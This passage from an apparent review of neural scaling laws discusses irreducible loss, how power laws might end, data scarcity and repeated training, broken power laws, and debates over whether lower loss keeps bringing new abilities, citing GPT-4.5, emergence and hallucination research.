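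Measuring E directly would require the true probabilities of text, which nobody has. Researchers instead extrapolate a fitted power law to infinite resources and use the remaining loss as their estimate. The estimate depends on the text, how it is split into tokens and how much context the model can read, so there is no single value for "language". It also depends on which resources the researchers take to infinity. Liu and colleagues, in their work on superposition, found that the losses of existing language models are close to a linear function of 1/width and extrapolate to a value above zero at infinite width. That value still includes errors from limited depth and training, so it is only an upper limit on E.

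Even fits to the same models differ. Earlier sections gave three sets of constants for the Chinchilla runs, from the original fit, Epoch AI's replication, and Liu and Gore's formula with exponents of one third. The table extends all three well beyond the measured range, with N and D growing by equal factors.

| | Original fit | One-third formula | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.785 | 1.82 |
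| Loss at Chinchilla's size | 1.94 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| With 100 times the computation | 1.81 | 1.87 | 1.89 |
| With a million times the computation | 1.72 | 1.80 | 1.83 |

The predictions differ by 0.03 nats at Chinchilla's size and by 0.11 nats with a million times more computation. These differences matter because Chinchilla's entire reducible loss is only 0.25 nats in the original fit and 0.16 in the replication. According to the original fit, a hundredfold increase in computation brings the loss to 1.81, just below the replication's estimate of the lower limit for any model.

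A wrong value of E can also look like a change in the exponent. If the true E is 1.82 and a researcher subtracts 1.69 from the loss, the remainder never falls below 0.13, so on logarithmic axes it levels off as if scaling had stopped working. If the researcher subtracts too much, the remainder drops towards zero too quickly and scaling seems to accelerate. Both distortions are greatest at the largest scales, where researchers have to look for the end of the power law.

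Kaplan and colleagues described a thought experiment that shows why E matters even though no model can reduce it. Suppose someone appends random tokens to every passage. No model can predict them, so every loss rises by the same constant and the curve of total loss looks flatter, although the models predict the real text exactly as well as before. The meaningful quantity is therefore how far the loss is above E. When that gap is small, a tiny drop in total loss can shrink it by a large proportion.

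### How the law ends in each theory

Most of the theories assume that some quantity is infinite, or at least very large, and the power law ends when a model reaches that quantity's actual limit.

The quantization model, for example, assumes an endless list of skills. Suppose instead that language requires only K of them. A model that has learned the first n then loses only on predictions that depend on skills n + 1 to K, so

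L − E ∝ n^(−(z−1)) − K^(−(z−1))

The reducible loss falls faster with a finite list of skills than with an endless one. With z = 1.34, it is already 46 percent lower when the model has learned a tenth of the skills. But a researcher who doesn't know E wouldn't notice the difference, because the term with K is a constant. If they fitted a power law plus a free constant, the free constant would absorb that term. The fit would be perfect, but its estimate of the irreducible loss would be too low. The loss would follow the fitted curve until the model had learned the last skill, then stop falling at a level above the fitted E.

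In the random-feature model of Maloney and colleagues, the M hidden variables behind the data play the same role. As long as N and D are below M, and with a well-chosen penalty on large weights, the loss closely follows

L ∝ (1/N + 1/D)^a − M^(−a)

which is once more a power law minus a constant. If there are more than M parameters and D approaches M, the loss drops to zero in proportion to 1 − D/M. Maloney and colleagues compare this sudden fall to a singularity. The loss levels off above zero only if N or D stays below M while the other keeps growing.

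That result assumes that every answer in the training data is exactly right. Text is partly unpredictable, so their version with random noise in the answers is closer to language. There, once N and D both exceed M, the error falls as 1/D whatever the value of a. The model can now represent every hidden variable, and the remaining error is the statistical error in a fixed set of weights, as in the table of word pairs from the first section. This change speeds up progress if a is below 1, as the exponents measured for language would suggest, and slows it if a is above 1. Maloney and colleagues propose that a switch to 1/D at some otherwise unexplained scale could be a sign that training has reached M. No experiment with language models had shown such a switch when they wrote in 2022.

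The theory of superposition has a similar limit. The lowest possible squared overlap among ν feature vectors in w dimensions, given earlier, is approximately

1/w − 1/ν

With a width of 5,000 and 50,000 features, roughly the number of tokens in a typical vocabulary, the overlap is 10 percent lower than 1/w. If models represent far more features than this, as seems likely, the difference is negligible at any current width. The error would vanish only when the width matched the number of features.

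Developers may stop widening their models long before that. Liu and colleagues observed that between about 70 and 700 billion parameters, existing models had grown mainly in depth. If width stays fixed, it limits how far extra depth can reduce the loss. By Liu and Gore's coefficients, the limited size of a model 8,192 wide and 80 layers deep adds 0.084 nats to its loss. Making the model ten times deeper lowers this to 0.050, but a model with the best shape and as many parameters as the deeper one would reach 0.038. A chart of loss against N for models that grow only in depth would show a falling exponent, even if the underlying laws for width and depth held exactly.

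### The context window and the last stage of training

In the horizon theory, more data lets a model use tokens from further back until the prediction horizon reaches the end of the context window. After that, additional text can only improve the use of tokens already within reach, and the loss approaches a floor, the entropy of the next token given a full window. A longer window removes this floor. Cagnetta and colleagues expected their prediction to fail once the horizon reached the end of the window, so they trained models with several window lengths and used the lowest loss at each dataset size.

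A rough estimate from WikiText suggests that current context windows would become a limit at several hundred trillion tokens of training data. With β = 0.94, doubling the horizon takes almost four times the data, so going from 32 tokens to 100,000 would take nearly 4 million times WikiText's roughly 100 million words. However, this estimate ignores the change in WikiText's correlations at about 32 tokens. With γ unchanged, α_D should rise if correlations fade more slowly beyond that distance and fall if they fade faster. Either would be a real change in the exponent, caused by the text, and no choice of window would undo it.

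The one-third law for training time ends when the model's predictions become nearly as peaked as the true ones. Let σ be the spread of the model's logits and σ* the spread it needs. The expansion that Liu and colleagues use for a single softmax simplifies to

L ∝ (1/σ)·(1 − σ/σ*)²

The loss is 19 percent below the simple 1/σ law when σ is a tenth of σ*, and 75 percent below it when σ is half of σ*. Close to σ*, the logits grow at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, so both the gap and the loss shrink exponentially.

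Their estimates suggest that the power law should end early. Since σ grows as t^(1/3), it should rise from 4.55, where the power law should begin, to 6.87, their estimate of σ* for language, in only about 3.4 times the training time. Yet the fits to the Pythia models don't turn exponential over a more than hundredfold range of training steps. The true σ* could be much larger, because 6.87 is only a lower limit and real text mixes nearly certain tokens with highly uncertain ones. The bottleneck could also lie in the attention layers, as the later version of the theory proposes, and nobody has measured how peaked attention ultimately needs to be. In either case, the theory can't currently be used to predict when or at what scale the power law will end.

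In all of these theories except the one about context windows, the reducible loss falls faster than the power law once a model has no more skills or features to learn, or no more sharpness to gain. The loss stops improving early when one resource stays fixed while the others grow. A curve that flattens well above the irreducible loss E is therefore better evidence of a bottleneck than of a model having learned everything there is to learn.

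### When the text runs out

Text is the resource most likely to stop growing. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that training computation is growing faster than the supply of natural text. They cite Villalobos and colleagues (2024), who estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 to 1,000 trillion) after adjusting for quality and repetition, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

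At 20 tokens per parameter, the stock of 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using about 46,000 times Chinchilla's computation. The data term would fall from Chinchilla's 0.163 nats to 0.036 in the original Chinchilla formula, and from 0.097 to 0.016 in the one-third formula. If the formulas hold that far, one pass over the whole stock would remove most of the loss that data can remove. Developers who train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal would use up the stock sooner.

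After that, they can go over the same text again. The number of training tokens D is then the number of unique tokens, U, times the number of passes, and the scaling formulas no longer say which of the two matters. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) proposed a formula in which each further pass is worth less than the one before, so that R repetitions after the first pass give an effective dataset of

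U·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

with R* of about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, which is nearly as good as new text. Any number of passes is worth at most about 16 times the unique text.

This limit was partly due to how Muennighoff's group trained its models. As Xu and colleagues point out, the group kept weight decay at the usual value of 0.1. Kim and colleagues (2025) later tuned it for repeated data and found that the best value was about 30 times higher. Strong weight decay makes it harder for a model to memorise individual passages, so the model can train on them more times before its predictions on new text get worse.

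Xu and colleagues confirmed the effect with a 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million unique tokens of web text. With a weight decay of 0.1 and the best number of passes over the data, the model reached a loss of 3.88. Tuning the weight decay and learning rate as well lowered the loss to 3.42. The difference of 0.46 nats is nearly twice Chinchilla's entire reducible loss, although losses on different text aren't strictly comparable.

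The same correction weakened the claim that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, make better use of scarce data. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, well below the ordinary model's 3.88. With strong weight decay, the two were about level, at 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one. The diffusion model's figure is an upper limit on its true loss, so the remaining gap doesn't show that it is worse. Most of its apparent advantage had come from poor regularization of the ordinary model.

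Masking seems to help a little on top of strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues had ordinary models predict the next token twice, once from the original text and once from a copy with random tokens masked. This lowered the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317, averaged over five runs. The loss of their smallest model, with 72 million parameters, fell by only 0.006. They estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, though each step takes more computation.

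### Are steps or unique data the limit?

Liu and Gore conclude from the one-third law that if the loss falls slowly because softmax makes gradients vanish, it depends fundamentally on training time. The data term in the usual formula is then a by-product of single-pass training, in which every step uses new text. Once a dataset is large and varied enough, they argue, further progress may come from more steps on the same text, so running out of text need not end the power law.

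The experiments on repeated data partly test whether the number of training steps is the only limit on loss. For every combination of model size and dataset, Xu and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the lowest loss, so more steps would not have helped. Across five model sizes and four datasets of 100 to 400 million unique tokens, models trained on less unique text had a higher loss, and the penalty grew with model size. If steps were the only limit, models of the same size should have reached the same loss on all four datasets.

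This counts against the claim for small datasets, but Liu and Gore made it only for datasets that are large enough. All of these runs had fewer than 6 unique tokens per parameter, and the lowest ratio was 0.07. A model trained on 300 trillion unique tokens would need more than 50 trillion parameters for its ratio to fall below 6. Muennighoff and colleagues found that with more unique tokens per parameter, the first few passes are nearly as good as new text, which fits the claim over a short range. Nobody has shown that the one-third law continues over tens or hundreds of passes.

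There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. The one-third law describes how the loss falls on the text the model trains on. In a single pass, every batch is new, so this is also the loss on unseen text. When text is repeated, the model can lower its training loss by assigning higher probability to passages it has memorized, which doesn't lower its loss on new text.

The practical advice also conflicts. Liu and colleagues' paper on the one-third law recommends against large weight decay because it holds back the large logits that peaked predictions require, while the work on repeated data finds large weight decay essential. Each recommendation may be right for its own setting, but a developer who reuses text to get more steps needs large weight decay, which, according to the theory, should make those steps less effective. I would read this differently if someone had found a way to prevent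 memorisation without restraining the logits, and masking might be a small step towards that.

The growing penalty for large models also conflicts with the Chinchilla formula. The formula's data term doesn't depend on N, so a shortage of text should raise the loss of a small model and a large one equally. Xu and colleagues found that this formula fits their runs poorly, and they propose one with five constants, called SoftQ, in which model size and data form a joint bottleneck. The idea comes from the skill-learning view, in which a small model gains little from additional text because it has no room for the rare skills the text would teach it, while a large model can use all of the text. SoftQ fitted Xu's runs, and those of Kim and colleagues, better than the Chinchilla formula or Muennighoff's approach did.

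Kaplan's joint formula and the random-feature model already coupled model size N and dataset size D. The evidence now favours a coupled formula when text is scarce and models train on it many times, but it would be premature to assume the same for a single pass over plentiful text.

### Formulas with bends

If an exponent can change, a formula with a single exponent will eventually mislead. Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a form that allows for any number of bends, and *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) is a more recent proposal of this kind. With one bend, and with x standing for N, D or C, the broken power law is

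L = E + b·x^(−α)·(1 + (x/x_0)^(1/f))^(−f·Δ)

Far below x_0, the last factor is close to 1 and the exponent is α. Far above x_0, the factor behaves like (x/x_0)^(−Δ), so the exponent becomes α + Δ. If Δ is negative, progress slows down. The constant f determines how gradual the change is. Each further bend requires another such factor, which adds three more constants.

The formula describes a bend well once there are measurements on both sides of it, but predicting a bend beforehand is much harder. If an exponent drops from 0.3 to 0.2 in a fairly sharp bend (f = 0.2), the reducible loss at half of x_0 is only 0.06 percent higher than it would be without the bend. For a reducible loss of 0.2 nats, that is about 0.0001 nats, too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs. A gradual bend (f = 1) has a larger early effect, raising the reducible loss by 1 percent at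 a tenth of x_0. But that is still only 0.002 nats, and a slightly different E or α would explain it equally well.

The prediction error beyond the bend is much larger than any sign of the bend in the earlier data. A thousandfold increase in x beyond the sharp bend leaves 25 percent of the reducible loss, instead of the 13 percent expected from the old exponent. A good fit over many orders of magnitude is therefore weak evidence against a bend just past the last measurement. Adding more constants to the formula doesn't help, because the data before the bend can't determine them.

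A theory could do better if it located the bend from something other than the loss curve. Most quantities that could locate it, such as the number of skills, hidden variables or features, are unknown for language, but anyone can measure the correlations between tokens before training a model. In WikiText, these correlations change at about 32 tokens, which is roughly the longest prediction horizon reached in Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments. Extending the horizon to 64 tokens should take only a few times more text of the same kind, which Wikipedia can supply. Training on successively larger parts of Wikipedia would show whether the slope of the loss changes at the point predicted from the correlations.

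## Do lower losses keep bringing new abilities?

A lower loss matters to users only if the model can do something new as a result. People who say scaling has "hit a limit" are often talking about this step, but they can mean three different things. Some mean that the reducible loss no longer falls along its power law. Others accept the law but think each further gain now costs more than it is worth. Others think the loss keeps falling without bringing useful new abilities. Researchers could check the first claim against a loss curve and the second against a budget, but they can check the third only by testing models on actual tasks.

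The cost complaint is the easiest to quantify. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of training budgets, estimates that a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion by 2030 if spending kept growing at its current pace. The computing power of these systems would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. With Chinchilla's α_C of 0.154, that would cut the reducible loss to 31 percent of its starting value. Once funding stops growing, computing power would grow only as chips get cheaper, by about 40 percent a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years. Even if the power law held throughout, progress from scale would slow to about a quarter of its former pace.

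### The sceptics' case

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, repeats an objection he first published in 2022. He argues that the curves of Kaplan and colleagues measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension, and that they are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's Law for computer chips arguably did. He points to xAI's Grok 3, which used 15 times the computation of Grok 2 but still made mistakes in basic arithmetic and spelling, invented an earthquake in Montana and could not label the parts of a bicycle. He grants that letting models reason for longer helps, but expects the gains to stay mostly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate huge numbers of examples with verified answers.

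Marcus's argument about data in *Breaking news* concerns how much is needed for each improvement. He cites a preprint which found that models trained on images and text need exponentially more data for each linear gain in performance. If every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points to a score, five such gains take 100,000 times the data. A power law in the loss also requires multiplying the data for each further improvement, so this finding isn't evidence that the law has failed.

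Sara Hooker, who worked at Google and Cohere before co-founding the startup Adaption Labs, argues instead that even if pre-training still brings gains, nobody will pay for them. In The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), she says that "just making the model bigger is done" because other methods now bring far larger gains with far less computation. In Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.'s Conventional Wisdom* (2026), she forecast that no leading laboratory would quadruple the size of its model within a year. Outsiders may never be able to check this forecast because developers seldom publish parameter counts.

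Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarises Hooker's evidence, which consists largely of small models that beat much bigger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over twenty times as many parameters. The amount of training data doesn't explain this result. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, but the Chinchilla formula still predicts a lower reducible loss for Falcon, 0.19 nats against 0.26. Better text or better training methods probably made up the difference. This supports Hooker's view that size predicts little when everything else changes too, but it doesn't show that enlarging a model with the same training recipe has stopped helping.

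### GPT-4.5 and what followed

The disappointment sceptics cite most often is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI later discontinued GPT-4.5, although its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

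GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4 in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. By the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in computation cuts the reducible loss by 30 percent. For the larger of the two models in the first section's table, that loss would fall from 0.124 to 0.087 nats per token, a drop of less than 0.04. GPT-4.5 could therefore have reached exactly the loss the formula predicts and still have disappointed its users.

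tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tried to check whether it did. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, so their training methods probably differed little. Extending the relation between their pre-training computation and their benchmark scores put GPT-4.5 on the trend or above it. The test is indirect, since it carries a trend from one company's models over to another's and uses scores instead of losses, but it counts against the idea that GPT-4.5 showed a breakdown.

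GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the returns on post-training, which follows pre-training. Most developers had used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they learned to use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Tripling post-training computation was now at least as useful as tripling pre-training computation, and a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

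Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could not simply apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, because experiments on such a large model take more time and chips than the company could spare while competitors were catching up. Getting large gains from little post-training compute was also only possible for a while. By one estimate, developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training budget that starts at a hundredth of the pre-training budget would match it in eight months.

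The defenders' best argument is therefore that pre-training paused because chips were scarce and a cheaper way to improve models became available. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. The next full step in the GPT series, with 10^27 operations of pre-training, would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months, and he did not expect such a run until 2027. Some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, still think that scaling language models is the wrong approach. But Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the belief that scaling will soon stop working as a hunch with little hard evidence.

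Capability scores kept rising. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which the best model scored about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The top score rose about 10 points a year before GPT-5 and 16 a year after it. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with smaller jumps at shorter intervals. Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on this index by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Astra was three points behind.

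Composite indices depend on which benchmarks go into them, but success rates on actual work have risen too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. GPT-4.5 was not a sign that AI progress in general had stalled.

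### Why rising scores do not test the law

None of these scores shows that the pre-training law still holds. Each reflects the combined effects of pre-training, reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering, and developers also improve their data and methods between models. The scores could have kept rising because of these other factors even if the pre-training curve had flattened in 2025.

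The effects of scale and method are hard to separate even in principle. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes improvements that help substantially only in large training runs. In one example, with invented numbers, a new architecture cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Someone who trained a small and a large model with it would see a steeper curve than with the old architecture, and could attribute the difference to either the new architecture or the extra computation.

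A direct test needs the loss of base models, which have only been pre-trained, plotted against the computation used to train them. Developers publish few such curves. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports a partial exception from November 2026, when OpenAI released figures on how the perplexity of its base models had improved over time. (Perplexity is e^L, the number of equally likely options in the first section.) OpenAI asked other developers to do the same, so that the figures could help to pace AI development. Such figures can show that the loss is still falling, but to test the law they would also have to include the computation and data used for each model and be measured on the same unseen text.

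### Curves for reinforcement learning and for time to think

Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own, but with a different shape. Its usual measure is the pass rate, the share of tasks solved, which can't exceed 1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study such curves and fitted them with an S-shape:

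R = R_0 + (A − R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computation used for reinforcement learning alone, R_0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. At C_mid the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

When C is far above C_mid, the remaining gap A − R falls in proportion to C^(−B). The upper end of the S is thus a power law plus a constant, where A corresponds to the irreducible loss. It has the same weakness as the loss formula, because a slightly higher ceiling with a smaller B can fit the same points. Khatri and colleagues still predicted the later part of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its early part. They found that many design choices changed only how fast the curve rises, while some changed the ceiling. The ceiling applies to one base model, training recipe and set of tasks, not to reinforcement learning in general.

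Computation at answer time also trades off against training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained programs to play Hex and found that a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the games. Those are also the odds in a lottery where each player's number of random draws is proportional to its computation and the highest draw wins. Extra search during play could make up for less training, and the tradeoff followed a simple rule. For language models, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts the hypothesis that doubling one kind of computation and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. If so, answer-time computation has the same diminishing returns as training, and the model must repeat it for every question.

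The shape of an answer-time curve can also come from the mix of question difficulties in the test. Suppose a model gets k tries at each question and a checker recognises a correct answer. If every question has a 50 percent chance of success per try, the share left unsolved is 0.5^k, which falls exponentially. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share left unsolved is 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law because the hardest questions usually need many more tries. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks in general and warns that their designers seldom choose the mix of difficulties deliberately.

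### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did well. If abilities arrive this way, we can't predict them from a smooth loss curve. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that these jumps often come from how the tasks are scored.

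Suppose a task, such as a long multiplication, has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. Let p be the accuracy on each step, and suppose the loss per step, −ln p, follows a power law, halving with every tenfold increase in computation. If the steps are independent, the chance of solving the task is p^10.

| Computation | Loss per step, nats | Accuracy per step | All ten steps right |
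|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 94% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 97% | 73% |

The smallest model answers about one in 22,000 questions correctly on average, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions. The next model would have an even chance of scoring zero. If both did, a researcher who saw only those scores would conclude that scale does not help with this task, because an ordinary test is too short to detect the smallest model's progress. Between the third row and the fifth, success jumps from 8 to 54 percent, although per-step accuracy rises more slowly there than at the start.

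Schaeffer's group found that over 92 percent of the claimed cases on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gave credit only for an exact match. The example also suggests why letting a model check its work helps so much. If the model in the fourth row caught and corrected half of its errors, its success rate would rise from 29 to 55 percent, about as much as it would with ten times the training computation.

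*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives Wei's reply to this criticism, which is that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter in practice, and that it is hard to know beforehand which smooth measure will predict them. Both sides can be right. A multiplication with nine correct steps is still wrong if another step fails, and the table would have let someone forecast the jump only if they had known which steps the task involves and measured them separately.

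Some jumps remain even with better measures. Du and colleagues plotted scores against pre-training loss and found tasks on which models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even when the measure gave partial credit. A skill that a network learns all at once, as in the parity experiments, would produce such a threshold.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power law in computation, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that evidence could refute the weak hypothesis but not the strong one, because the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. Forecasting a larger model's performance on a named task before anyone trains it would answer their objection.

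### Forecasting a task from the loss

The simplest way to forecast a task score is to assume that it changes linearly with some transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues and found this pattern in only 18, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

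The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another collection of web text, using HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Both groups followed the same curve when they measured the loss on C4, but the C4 models looked far better at a given loss when they measured it on computer code. On another task, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which group looked better.

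The 39 percent figure depends partly on how researchers tested the tasks and which models they included. Two studies had ten tasks in common. On one task, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer choices. On another, the trend was missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some tasks may therefore look irregular only because researchers measured them badly, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better technique could overcome the problem.

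Their result is compatible with a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models trained on the same data to the same pre-training loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. The two seem to clash, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), who rely on this finding in *Small-Scale Experiments*, explain that the loss can determine what a model is able to do even if nobody knows in advance which ability goes with which loss. On this reading, a lower loss keeps changing what models can do as long as the data stays fixed, but the loss curve alone doesn't show what the change will be.

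An average also discards information. Two models with the same average loss can have very different losses on individual tokens. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tried to use this by training a small network to forecast the scores of other models. The usual formula, which they took as the standard to beat, is an S-shaped function of the average loss:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k·(L − L_0)))

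Here b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the possible gain, L_0 is the loss at which the model has made half that gain, and k is the steepness of the curve. The network receives a model's scores so far and the probabilities it assigns to 256,000 separate pieces of text. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks.

The network predicted the scores for the rest of each new run from those in the first fifth of training. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped formula, even though the formula used the true losses from later in training. It correctly predicted which of two training setups would end up better 76.6 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for the formula. The network also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

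On the ten benchmarks that Hu and colleagues list separately, the formula's average error is 3.6 points and the full network's is 1.8. A version of the network that received only past scores, with no loss information, reached 2.1, while a version that received the average loss did worse, at 2.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from using past scores on the task itself, and the average loss apparently made the predictions worse. This weakens the case for forecasts based on loss alone. Relying on past scores also limits the method, because they give the network little information when a task shows no progress in the first fifth of training.

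Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, take the opposite approach and claim that a single formula can extrapolate both losses and task scores more accurately than earlier formulas. In Hu's comparison, the earlier broken power law of Caballero and colleagues did about as badly as the S-shaped formula. That comparison did not include their newer formula.

### Must larger models keep stating falsehoods?

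A stronger objection is that some abilities stay out of reach however large N, D or C become. The best-developed argument of this kind concerns hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. In 2023, Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated language model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur in the kind of text it models, must produce falsehoods at a certain minimum rate.

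The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. By an old result in statistics, the share of these facts that appear only once in the training text is a good estimate of the chance that the next one from the same source will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about that much probability to statements that aren't in the text, but it has no basis for separating the true ones from the false ones. If a person's birthday isn't in the text, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, for example, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

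More parameters or more passes over the same text would not lower this minimum rate of falsehoods, but more text could. The expected share of facts that appear only once in the text is almost exactly the error of Hutter's memorising learner, so if fact frequencies follow a power law, the minimum falls with the same exponent as that error. With a z of 1.34, ten times as much text would cut it to 56 percent of its previous value.

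The theorem also assumes that the model has to answer, so it doesn't apply to a model that responds "I don't know" or looks the birthday up. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so that guessing can only help the score. They propose subtracting points for errors. With a penalty of 9 points, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent confident. The theorem thus supports Marcus's complaint about hallucinations for base models, but the remedy lies in post-training and scoring. Learning to abstain may even make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, in which case its loss would rise even as it became more useful.

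### Causal confusion

Another argument for a ceiling is that pre-training only shows a model what other people did. Suppose that a prize lies behind one of two doors, and that every transcript in the training data comes from an expert who knew which one. A model that imitates these experts without knowing where the prize is opens each door half of the time. It then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, because the experts' choices were, and becomes certain of success. But its choice was a guess, so its real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues analysed this error in 2021 and called it a self-induced delusion of sequence models.

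Scale can't fix the delusion, because the pattern in the transcripts is real and more data of the same kind makes the delusion worse. But the argument holds only if the actors in the transcripts always know something the model doesn't, and real text also contains people who guess and fail. Ortega and colleagues showed that a model can learn to treat its actions correctly if its training includes feedback on them, which reinforcement learning supplies. Pure imitation of text may well be limited in this way, but leading developers no longer rely on it alone.

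### Claims of inability that later models overtook

Inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, once looked like direct evidence of a ceiling. McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to find such tasks and selected eleven. In one, someone accepts a bad bet and wins, and the model must say whether accepting was the right decision. Larger models were more likely to judge the decision by its outcome and say yes.

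Several of these trends reversed at larger scale, as both *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) note. Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling, and on six the scores fell and then rose. Scale alone is a fair explanation for these reversals, because the PaLM models differ mainly in size. GPT-4 later got the bad-bet questions right too, but by then OpenAI had changed much more than size. Lourie and colleagues' irregular results come from models that are small by 2026 standards, so some of their downward trends may also reverse at larger scale.

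Scale alone did not bring language models up to human level at understanding implied meaning, which Marcus once offered as an example of a task that might not scale. A person who answers "I wore gloves" when asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" means no, but Ruis and colleagues found in 2022 that most language models interpreted such replies little better than chance. In the final version of their study a year later, GPT-4 matched the average person when prompted to reason step by step. Ruis and colleagues attributed the differences between models largely to the type of fine-tuning, and most models without the right type stayed close to chance.

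AI systems have improved enormously at mathematics since Marcus complained about Grok 3. According to Zvi, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A result like this refutes the claim that such systems can't do serious mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about pure scaling, since Marcus expected reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to work in mathematics, because a computer can check the answers.

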